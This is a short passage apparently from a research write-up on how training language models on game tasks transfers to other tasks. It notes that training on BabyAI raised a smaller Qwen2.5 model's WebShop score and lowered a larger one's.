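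The starting model's strength is more useful for interpreting a gain on other tasks than for predicting one. Weak models have the most room to improve, but some of their improvement is basic competence that any training would supply. Two sizes of the same model can also react in opposite ways to the same training. Training on BabyAI raised the smaller Qwen2.5 model's WebShop score by 13 points and lowered the larger one's by 18. A developer who wants to know whether poker training will help a particular model on other tasks has to train that model and test it on those tasks.
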